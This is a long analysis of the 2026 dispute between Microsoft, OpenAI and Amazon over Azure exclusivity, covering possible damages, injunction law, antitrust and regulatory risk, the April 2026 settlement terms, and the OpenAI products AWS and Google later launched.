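Suppose OpenAI sold $100 million of runtime services through AWS. Index.vn put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions at 20%, and the two companies had confirmed that their revenue share also covered sales through other clouds. If the same rate applied, Microsoft would receive $20 million. If all those sales were made on Azure instead, Microsoft would also earn a profit on the computing, which might be another $15 million.

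But some of the customers would never have come to Azure. If only half would have come, Microsoft would have earned $17.5 million without the breach, less than the $20 million it earned with it, so it would have no loss on these sales to claim. If four in five would have come, it would have earned $28 million and could claim the $8 million difference. With these figures, the breach costs Microsoft money only if more than about 57% of the customers would have chosen Azure.

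This calculation leaves out the other Azure services that these customers might have bought over the next ten years, which probably mattered most to Microsoft. Courts are reluctant to award damages for such uncertain profits. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), a county broke its promise to build a domed stadium, and the company that was to manage it for 20 years claimed its lost profits. New York's highest court refused to award them because the estimate rested on too many assumptions about a business that had never opened. Microsoft would have been in a better position because it had years of Azure sales records, but it would still have needed to show what particular customers would have bought.

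The contract may have limited any damages Microsoft could win. Technology companies often agree to cap their liability or rule out claims for lost profits, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has disclosed whether they did so. If such a clause protected only OpenAI, it would not have limited a claim against Amazon for interfering with the contract. That claim could also have led to punitive damages, which courts rarely award for breach of contract alone.

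### Stopping the launch

The difficulty of pricing the loss would have helped Microsoft ask for an injunction. The US Supreme Court set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of the US Navy's sonar on whales. The party asking for the order must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends;
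- the balance of hardship favours it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

A suit that included Amazon would probably have gone to a state court. Microsoft and Amazon are both headquartered in Washington State, and federal courts generally do not hear state-law disputes when a plaintiff and a defendant share a home state. State courts use tests broadly similar to those in federal courts.

Microsoft's chances of winning were slightly better than even if OpenAI's models ran on AWS without direct access for customers, which might just have satisfied the first condition. Irreparable harm would have been harder to prove. In *Dominion Video Satellite v. EchoStar* (2004), a Christian broadcaster had an exclusive right to show Christian programmes on a satellite service, and its partner began carrying other Christian channels. A federal appeals court overturned the broadcaster's preliminary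 injunction, holding that a breach of exclusivity does not by itself prove irreparable harm, even if the contract says it does.

Microsoft could have answered that customers who built their agents on AWS would be very hard to win back. Bickley, the Info-Tech analyst, told Network World that he expected Frontier on AWS to be "quite sticky and difficult to migrate off of", because AWS would hold both a customer's data and the software coordinating its agents. By the time Microsoft won at trial, many of the customers it wanted might have rebuilt important parts of their business around Amazon's service.

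OpenAI and Amazon would have replied that AWS keeps records of what customers use, so an expert could calculate the lost inference income later. They could also have pointed out that Microsoft publicly welcomed the collaboration in February. Courts are sceptical when a party claims an emergency after waiting to act. Time spent negotiating is a reasonable excuse for some delay, but it gets weaker with each month.

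On the balance of hardship, OpenAI could have argued that an injunction would delay a product central to its partnership with Amazon, while Microsoft was very profitable and could wait for its money. The public interest could have favoured either side. Courts want companies to keep their contracts, but an injunction would have left AWS customers with fewer products to choose from.

Microsoft would also normally have had to provide security, a sum to compensate OpenAI and Amazon if the injunction turned out to be unjustified. With so much money involved, the judge might have set the amount very high.

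In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to grant a preliminary injunction against the company's conversion to a for-profit and offered an early trial instead. Microsoft would probably have got a similar answer if it had asked a judge to block the whole product. An order sending model calls to Azure was more realistic, because it would have protected Microsoft's position with less harm to everyone else.

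### Why the threat had force

OpenAI had reason to fear a lawsuit even if it expected to win. Amazon still owed it $35 billion, and that commitment would expire at the end of 2028. Musk's case took about 20 months to go from federal complaint to trial. At the same pace, a suit filed in March 2026 would have come to trial in November 2027, and an appeal could have lasted beyond the deadline.

A lawsuit would not have cancelled Amazon's commitment, but it could have delayed the events that obliged Amazon to pay, including a US stock market listing. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, OpenAI was aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026 at a reported valuation of $852 billion. A company going public in the United States must describe significant lawsuits and risks in its prospectus. OpenAI would have had to warn investors that a court might close one of its most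 important new sales channels, in a case brought by one of its largest shareholders.

Even without a lawsuit, the uncertainty could also have discouraged customers. Bickley advised companies considering Frontier on AWS to "proceed with caution", but said the threat should not scare them away. A hospital planning to run its appointments through the new service, for example, would have wanted to know whether a judge might shut it down.

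In April, CNBC obtained a staff memo from OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that showed how much the company wanted to sell through Amazon. In the central passage, which GeekWire and Quartz also quote, Dresser wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Bedrock. She called demand since the Amazon announcement "frankly staggering". According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), she also told staff that OpenAI was working flat out to make AWS "a scaled distribution channel".

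Dresser was writing to motivate a sales team, and the published passages contain no figures for orders or revenue. Still, her memo is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities. In court, Microsoft could have cited the demand as a sign of the business Azure stood to lose, while OpenAI could have used the same sentence to show that these customers were already on Amazon's cloud and had not been willing to move to Azure.

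### What Microsoft had at stake in OpenAI

Any damage to OpenAI would also have hurt Microsoft. Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27% at $135 billion in October 2025. At the $730 billion valuation investors accepted in February, a 27% stake was worth about $197 billion. If a lawsuit had cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would have lost nearly $20 billion on paper, more than it had invested in the company since 2019.

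OpenAI had also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It could pay for them only by selling more or raising more money, and Amazon's investment was one of its largest sources of new money. Microsoft was therefore threatening a deal that would help its biggest cloud customer pay its bills. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's sales on other clouds, so it would have earned something from the AWS product even if it lost in court.

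The two companies were also about to defend themselves together against Musk's lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers threw out a claim that Microsoft had enriched itself unjustly, but left a jury to decide whether it had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors. She wrote that Musk had identified "considerable evidence" that Microsoft actually knew of wrongdoing.

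Axios reported that Musk's side put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Musk also wanted changes to OpenAI's corporate structure, on which Microsoft's stake depended. If Microsoft had filed a complaint in March accusing OpenAI of evading its promises, Musk's lawyers could have quoted it to the jury a few weeks later. Musk began his testimony on 28 April, the day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced their settlement.

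### How competition law treats exclusive dealing

An exclusive contract is usually legal in the United States. Courts ask how much of a market it closes to competitors, for how long, and whether there is a good business reason for it. In the leading case, *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), a power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out, claiming that the contract violated antitrust law, and the power company sued to have it declared valid. The Supreme Court ruled for the power company because the contract affected less than 1% of the relevant coal market.

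OpenAI could have tried the coal supplier's argument. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that, during that year's negotiations, OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Azure's exclusivity kept every other cloud from hosting OpenAI's API and could last until 2030. But competing clouds could still offer models from Anthropic, Google and others, and a court would be unlikely to treat OpenAI's models as a separate market. Microsoft also had a good business reason for the exclusivity, since it had spent billions of dollars on OpenAI and built supercomputers for it.

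Microsoft's own antitrust history was less helpful to its case. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through exclusive deals with internet providers that kept competing web browsers away from users. The court noted that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can be illegal even if they cover less of the market than the 40% or 50% usually required. This stricter rule would have been difficult to apply to Azure, which was smaller than AWS and did not have a monopoly in cloud computing.

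Amazon would have been an awkward ally in this argument. It had negotiated the right to be the only third-party cloud distributing Frontier. It had also committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic and was that company's primary cloud partner, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* notes. A ruling that such partnerships were illegal could have hurt Amazon as much as Microsoft.

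### The regulators in March 2026

Attention from regulators was a bigger risk to Microsoft than an antitrust defence by OpenAI. In March, Windows Central's *Microsoft is reportedly considering suing OpenAI after Amazon’s $50B deal* gave that risk as a reason to doubt that Microsoft would sue, citing US, UK and EU investigations into Microsoft's cloud licensing. Particle.news' *Microsoft Weighs Lawsuit Over OpenAI’s $50 Billion AWS ‘Frontier’ Deal* traces the point to a source quoted by the Financial Times.

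The licensing complaint is that Microsoft makes it more expensive to run products such as Windows Server on competing clouds than on Azure. The three inquiries had reached different stages:

- In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been conducting a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud licensing, since late 2024.
- In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority had concluded in July 2025 that the licensing terms harmed competition from AWS and Google. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider using its new powers over large technology companies against both Microsoft and AWS.
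- In the EU, the European Commission had begun examining in November 2025 whether Azure and AWS should face the special obligations of the Digital Markets Act. This inquiry covered their power in cloud computing more generally.

A lawsuit to keep OpenAI's models on Azure would have given all three regulators a new example of Microsoft using a popular product to strengthen its cloud business. It could also have led Britain's competition authority to reconsider whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In March 2025, the authority decided not to investigate the partnership as a merger because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. That would have been harder for Microsoft to argue after persuading a judge to block part of OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

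In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic (FTC, 2025). The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers, limit other companies' access to computing and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. They did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law.

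### The ChatGPT users' lawsuit

A group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers had gone further, suing Microsoft in a federal court in California on 13 October 2025. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, they called Microsoft OpenAI's "horizontal competitor", meaning a company that sells the same kind of product. They alleged that a secret agreement had let Microsoft control OpenAI's supply of computing and that the resulting shortage had inflated ChatGPT's prices. They claimed that ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much per token as its competitors during a price war in February 2025.

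The subscribers wanted compensation for overcharges since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. According to PYMNTS, they said Microsoft's control loosened only in June 2025, when OpenAI began buying computing from Google. They asked for triple damages, which US antitrust law allows, and for an injunction that could separate Microsoft's generative AI business from the rest of the company, according to *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (Mealey's, 2025).

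The subscribers' case was about where OpenAI bought its computing. The dispute with Amazon was about where OpenAI could run its products for customers, so a ruling on one would not have decided the other. But the timing was bad for Microsoft. MLex reported that at a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft's lawyers asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the subscribers' case, arguing that the alleged injury was indirect and speculative. To win a preliminary injunction against OpenAI, Microsoft would have had to argue that its exclusive rights gave it a market position that money could not replace. The subscribers' lawyers would have quoted that argument, even though the two arguments concern different injuries and don't strictly contradict each other.

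In September 2026, Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If he accepted Microsoft's argument about indirect injury, he ruled only that these customers could not sue over the restriction and did not decide whether the restriction was legal. The ruling came too late to affect Microsoft's decision in the spring, when the antitrust claim was still a risk.

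### A serious claim or a bargaining move

There is good evidence that Microsoft believed its claim. Its spokesperson referred on the record to OpenAI's "legal obligation", which The Decoder took as a warning. The Information later reported that OpenAI thought its contract allowed the Amazon arrangement, that Microsoft disagreed, and that Nadella and Altman then held a series of meetings. Chief executives rarely spend weeks on a dispute their lawyers consider hopeless. The published terms also gave Microsoft a reasonable case.

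The evidence that Microsoft wanted to avoid a lawsuit is at least as good. The companies were already negotiating when the threat appeared in the Financial Times, and BTW Media found no court filing afterwards. Bickley called the threat "standard fare" for disputes between large technology companies and expected them to negotiate a solution. Windows Central reported that a person close to Microsoft said "the last thing OpenAI needs is another court case right now", which is a comment on OpenAI's vulnerability, not on what the contract means. OpenAI's side also used the press. According to Particle.news, a person familiar with OpenAI's position told the Financial Times that the runtime offered no backdoor to the stateless models.

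The threat was most likely a bargaining move based on a claim that Microsoft took seriously. It worked only because OpenAI had to believe that Microsoft might sue, and Microsoft had a strong reason to sue if the talks failed. If Microsoft had let AWS launch the runtime without protest, OpenAI could have argued later that Microsoft had accepted that the contract allowed it, and other cloud companies would have asked for the same product. If AWS had launched, Microsoft's most sensible response would have been to ask a court for a declaration and an order sending the model calls to Azure, while leaving the rest of the Amazon deal alone.

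## The April 2026 agreement and what followed

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft gave up the right it had threatened to defend in court. OpenAI can now serve all its products from any cloud, so for new business it no longer matters whether a product counts as an API product or whether it is stateless. As in October, the two companies published only a summary of the contract. The text, identical on both websites, has five short points and gives no sums of money.

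### The terms and what they replaced

| Subject | Before 27 April 2026 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI's products can run | API products only on Azure, with a few exceptions | Any cloud |
| Order of release | No published rule | First on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities" |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
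| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from OpenAI products | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, until an expert panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

The fifth point in the companies' text, that Microsoft remains a major shareholder, changed nothing.

The freedom to use any cloud covers ordinary API access, the Stateful Runtime Environment and Frontier. It also appears to override the February promise that OpenAI's first-party products would stay on Azure. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, thought the deal "seems to give what was already happening Microsoft's official blessing", because OpenAI had already made agreements with AWS and Google Cloud. This is true of the computing OpenAI buys, but it understates the change for customers, because before 27 April no rival cloud offered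 OpenAI's main models to customers in general through an API.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", a phrase that neither company defined. OpenAI had publicly committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, more than the $138 billion it had committed to AWS. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention the Azure commitment in April, and it presumably still stands.

The change to the licence removed the other possible obstacle for Amazon, because OpenAI can now license its models to AWS on any terms the two companies agree on. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this was the second time in six months that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had shrunk. The first was the October agreement, which excluded technology for OpenAI's planned consumer devices.

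The payments from OpenAI to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, compared the companies' statements and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. In February they had confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. In April they wrote that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

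The new terms help Microsoft if AGI is verified before 2030 and hurt it otherwise. If a panel had verified AGI in 2028, the old terms would have ended the revenue share then, while the new ones let it run for two more years. Stocktwits' *Microsoft Loses Exclusive Access To OpenAI Models In Partnership Reset* points out that in October the companies had set AGI as the end of the arrangement. If nobody had achieved it by 2030, Microsoft could have expected to keep collecting. Nadella did not expect AGI soon, so he probably thought it more likely that 2030 would come first.

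### "Cannot and chooses not to"

Many reports changed "and" to "or" in the exception to the rule on releasing products first on Azure. The official text has "and" on both companies' websites. Foley wrote that the rule applies unless Microsoft is "unable or unwilling" to supply what a product needs. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* has "cannot or chooses not to", and w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access* (2026) has "unable or declines".

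Suppose OpenAI develops a video model that needs a kind of chip Azure doesn't have. If Microsoft does not want to buy the chips, OpenAI can release the model elsewhere first under either wording. If Microsoft plans to install them within six months, "or" would let OpenAI go to AWS immediately, because Azure cannot support the model today. With "and", Microsoft could argue that OpenAI has to wait, because Microsoft has not chosen to turn the model down.

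If Azure has the chips but Microsoft doesn't want the product, only half of the condition in the official wording is met, because Microsoft could support it. Read literally, the wording would then require OpenAI to release the product first on Azure even though Microsoft had refused it. The companies can hardly have intended this. The journalists' version makes more sense here and may be what the contract contains.

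But "and" could also be deliberate, to give Microsoft time to catch up when it lacks something. Both companies published the word, so it was not a typing error by one web editor, though it could still be a mistake in the text they shared.

The companies also did not state how long Azure's lead has to be. A lead of a few hours would barely affect OpenAI and Amazon, while a lead of three months would still give customers who want the newest model a reason to choose Microsoft. AWS was offering OpenAI's latest models within a day of the agreement, which suggests that any required lead is short, at least for models that were already on the market.

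### Twenty per cent, up to a cap

SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, reported that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from products such as ChatGPT subscriptions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the same percentage. At that rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2 billion on $10 billion of sales through AWS, even if none of the computing ran on Microsoft's servers.

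This assumes that sales through AWS count in full. They probably do, because the revenue share already covered other clouds and the companies kept the percentage in April. It is less clear which amount the percentage applies to. If customers paid AWS $10 billion and AWS kept $3 billion, Microsoft would receive $1.4 billion if its share applied only to the remaining $7 billion.

The companies have not published the cap. On 11 May, Reuters (2026) relayed a report by The Information that it was $38 billion. The figure is credible, but it comes from one anonymous person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither company had responded to its request for comment.

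At a 20% rate, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales. The $10 billion sold through AWS would use up about a twentieth of the cap. If OpenAI had already paid $37 billion, the same sales would bring Microsoft only $1 billion, and later sales would bring it nothing. The companies have not disclosed whether payments made before April count towards the cap.

Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Adding the $38 billion cap implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $135 billion, on sales of $675 billion. That is an extremely optimistic sales figure for less than five years. If OpenAI came close to it, it would reach the cap long before 2030, and a sale through AWS would then bring Microsoft its money sooner without increasing the total.

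Microsoft's interest in which cloud provider OpenAI's customers choose therefore changes once OpenAI reaches the cap. Until then, Microsoft gets some compensation for each customer who chooses AWS. Afterwards, it benefits only through its shares in OpenAI.

When an insurer buys access to an OpenAI model from Microsoft, Microsoft now keeps the full price instead of passing part of it on to OpenAI, as it previously had to. Malik (2026), in *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*, describes this as royalty-free access to the models for six years. As far as the published terms show, OpenAI earns nothing directly from these sales, so it has a strong reason to win the insurer as its own customer or to send it to AWS. Microsoft has an equally strong reason to make the sale itself.

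### Who gave up what

Bloomberg described the agreement as an exchange in which Microsoft ended its exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. Microsoft also lost its exclusive licence and accepted a cap on its income from OpenAI's sales. In return, it got a payment schedule that a declaration of AGI could not end early, and the right to have OpenAI's products first.

The exclusivity was due to end in 2030 at the latest, so Microsoft gave up less than five years of it, though those years were likely to be valuable.

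OpenAI gave up its income from Microsoft's resales and the possibility of ending its own payments by achieving AGI. In return, it gained a limit on what it owes and access to customers on every large cloud. Amazon gave up nothing in the announced terms. It had paid for a product that might have led to a lawsuit, and could now sell both that product and direct access to the models.

Foley's colleagues at Directions on Microsoft saw advantages for both sides. Wes Miller thought the deal would help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in. He also saw it as acknowledging that neither company clearly led any more. David Berry argued that both benefit from a market in which customers use several suppliers, but not equally, because Microsoft can pick the best models from any developer, while OpenAI has to be among the best to attract cloud providers. He noted that Microsoft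 was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic.

Nadella presented the deal as good for Microsoft. On an earnings call two days later, he said Microsoft still had OpenAI's most advanced models and agent products through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", eWeek reported. He had an incentive to sound positive, because investors had just learned that Azure had lost its exclusivity. But the licence is valuable, and no competitor is known to have similar terms.

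Both companies did better than they would have in a lawsuit, but OpenAI gained more relative to the October contract, because it got rid of the restriction its sales staff complained about most and may save tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft would recover part of that saving through its 27% stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI saved $97 billion and its value rose by the full amount, Microsoft's share would be about $26 billion.

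### What AWS began to sell

Amazon needed only a day to announce its first products under the new terms. Amazon (2026) keeps a dated record of the launches through September, and OpenAI announced the later ones:

- 28 April: OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents enter limited preview, open only to selected customers.
- June: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex become generally available on Bedrock.
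- 9 July: three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, become generally available.
- 11 August: eligible customers get two services for cybersecurity work, including the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber.
- 8 September: GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, becomes generally available.
- 9 November: ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for organisations, goes on sale in AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software.
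- 1 December: eligible customers get GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI lists Managed Agents as being in public preview.

OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.5 among the models it was launching on Bedrock, but Malik wrote that on the first day GPT-5.4 was available and GPT-5.5 was still to come. Few customers could use the models before June, when OpenAI announced general availability, including in the AWS regions reserved for US government work.

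The first offering AWS released to all customers was direct access to OpenAI's models, which would have been the hardest to defend under the old contract. Amazon and OpenAI had spent months explaining why their managed product was different from direct access.

AWS customers pay the same prices for the GPT-5.6 models as they would pay OpenAI, according to Amazon, and the spending counts towards their existing AWS commitments. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company over several years in return for a discount. If a retailer has promised AWS $50 million and used only $40 million, it can spend the rest on OpenAI's models without asking its finance department for a new budget. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, pointed to these committed budgets in an interview that the trade publication CRN published in November (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s AWS,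 Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*).

Unlike the models on Bedrock, ChatGPT Enterprise's listing on AWS Marketplace is a distribution arrangement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace* describes it as a simpler way to buy and manage the product through an existing AWS account. Customers get the same features at the same time as those who buy directly from OpenAI. The October terms would probably have allowed this sale as well.

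How much all this has earned is unknown. In its announcement of 1 December, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since customers had been waiting for these models and a company that starts from nothing can easily grow fastest, but it shows little about the size of the business. In October, Fried (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that neither OpenAI nor Amazon had given a figure for it.

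OpenAI also appears to be paying to encourage use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), OpenAI is funding up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services to spend on its security models by the end of March 2027. Each customer gets $50,000, so the credits could cover up to 500 customers. The total is small for either company, and JPMorgan Chase was already using the models on Bedrock to test its defences.

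### Whether the promised runtime and Frontier arrived

Bedrock Managed Agents is the Stateful Runtime Environment under another name, or at least its direct successor. AWS describes it as a jointly developed product with a "managed runtime" for inference, memory and skills, which matches what OpenAI and Amazon promised in February.

The companies only partly met their schedule. They had expected to launch Managed Agents within a few months, and selected customers got a preview after two months. But on 1 December, nine months after the original announcement, OpenAI still described it as a public preview, which cloud companies usually advise customers not to rely on for important work. By then Amazon had made at least six OpenAI models generally available on Bedrock.

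One reason may be that the product is harder to build. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, called the work with OpenAI an "ongoing engineering project" to build a new generation of harness, and he expected agents to run "for hours, days, weeks, years" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With 'Elastic Pricing'*). A system that has to keep an agent's permissions and memory intact for a year needs much more testing than one that answers a single request.

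The new contract may also have made the product less urgent. In February it was the only way OpenAI could hope to offer its main models to ordinary AWS customers. Since June those customers have been able to call the models directly and build their own agents with AgentCore or other software, so Managed Agents now has to be better than what they can build themselves.

There is no good evidence that AWS had started selling Frontier by early December 2026. Frontier does not appear in Amazon's record of OpenAI launches. Haranas' November overview of OpenAI products sold through AWS lists GPT and open-weight models, Codex, and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and financial services, but not Frontier. The overview was not meant to be complete, and AWS could be selling Frontier privately to a few large companies. Still, OpenAI promotes its other AWS products heavily, and it would be odd for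 it not to mention the one that started the dispute.

If AWS has not begun to sell Frontier, its exclusive right to distribute the product has so far been worth little.

### Google and Oracle

OpenAI's models are also coming to Google Cloud, although by late November only a few customers could use them there. On 21 October OpenAI announced that it would put its most advanced models and Codex into Google's Model Garden, a model catalogue that works much like Bedrock. Fried reported that general availability was planned for the coming weeks.

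According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026), Google at first let only invited companies use GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They could use the models for development and internal testing, but not in products for their own customers. A month later Kapase told Haranas that OpenAI was "just starting that Google experience", with "a few pilots with a few customers". But Haranas wrote in the same article that companies could buy the models directly through Google's marketplace. Kapase was in a better position to know, so the service was probably still limited.

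Oracle's customers in the United States can buy the OpenAI API, Codex and ChatGPT Work through Oracle's marketplace. The October terms might have allowed this if Oracle only handled the sale and the models ran on Azure. The Google arrangement would have broken those terms, because Google's customers reach the models through Google's own APIs, a service the old contract would have reserved for Azure.

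The Google deal is better evidence of the April agreement's effect than the AWS launches. Amazon and OpenAI had planned to sell a product together before Microsoft relented, and might have done so anyway. Google had only supplied OpenAI with computing, and no such product was in dispute. Google now sells OpenAI's models alongside its own Gemini models, which Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried he saw as a sign of confidence. He expected that once every cloud had the top models, the advantage would go to "whoever does the best job with a company's data, governance, and costs".

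Nadella had hoped for the same advantage for Azure, but OpenAI's models can no longer bring in customers who already have accounts with another cloud provider.

### Amazon's last $35 billion

Amazon paid for all its OpenAI shares far earlier than it had to. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026, which Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes, records the first $15 billion, in preferred stock. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports the rest from a filing of 31 July:

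| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $15.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $13.7 billion |
| After 30 June 2026 | $21.3 billion |
| Total | $50.0 billion |

The commitment letter had given Amazon until the end of 2028 to pay the rest. Amazon did not explain in the filing why it paid so soon. The Information noted that OpenAI had not gone public.

Under the letter, either of the events that obliged Amazon to pay would have required the whole $35 billion, so the $13.7 billion payment looks like a voluntary purchase. The $21.3 billion could have been voluntary too, or OpenAI could have met its milestones. The listing clause is a less likely cause because it applied only once OpenAI had published its registration form, which was still confidential in June.

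Published accounts of Amazon's filings do not connect its payments to the settlement. Amazon may have paid because the threat of a lawsuit had gone. The timing is consistent with this, since the $35 billion was tied to the collaboration agreement and Microsoft's objections had put that agreement in doubt. Amazon may also have had other reasons, such as buying at a fixed price before OpenAI became more valuable.

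### Azure and AWS before and after

AWS grew much faster after the agreement, but the agreement can explain only a small part of this. From April to June 2026, AWS revenue rose 36.8% from a year earlier to $42.2 billion. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) calls this its fastest growth in 18 quarters. Amazon (2026) put annualized revenue at $169 billion. By early December, *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) was describing AWS as a $184 billion business, which would mean further growth of about 9% if that figure is also annualized revenue.

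OpenAI's models became generally available on AWS only in June, so they added to second-quarter revenue for a few weeks at most. Even if they brought in $500 million in that time, which would be a remarkable start, AWS would still have grown by 35.2% without that money.

The rest of Amazon's AI business was already growing quickly. Amazon reported that AWS's annual AI revenue had passed $25 billion and had at least doubled in a year. On those figures, AI accounted for between a quarter and just over half of AWS's revenue growth, including revenue from the models of Anthropic and other developers. Amazon also pointed to very large commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to use its Trainium chips. OpenAI made its commitment in February, and what it pays for computing counts as AWS revenue regardless of who may host its API.

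AWS was also short of capacity. Gerut (2026) reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* that Amazon did not expect even $220 billion to be enough to meet demand. When a cloud is full, a new product can attract customers without adding much revenue, because the chips that run it are no longer available for other work. The effect of OpenAI's models on AWS may therefore become clearer only as Amazon opens more data centres.

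Azure was growing at a similar rate before the agreement. VectorShift puts its growth at 40% in the quarter to September 2025, just before the October contract. Microsoft's AI business passed an annual rate of $37 billion in the quarter to March 2026, the last before the exclusivity ended, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). That was well above the AWS figure for the following quarter, although the two companies may not count the same products as AI.

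These numbers do not measure whether customers have moved from Azure to AWS, and Azure's growth rate would be a poor guide. OpenAI's spending on Azure adds to Microsoft's cloud revenue and could hide the loss of many smaller customers. A bank that keeps its Azure account but builds its next agent on Bedrock would not count as a lost customer either. The clearest evidence would be how much customers use OpenAI's models on each cloud, which none of the companies has published.
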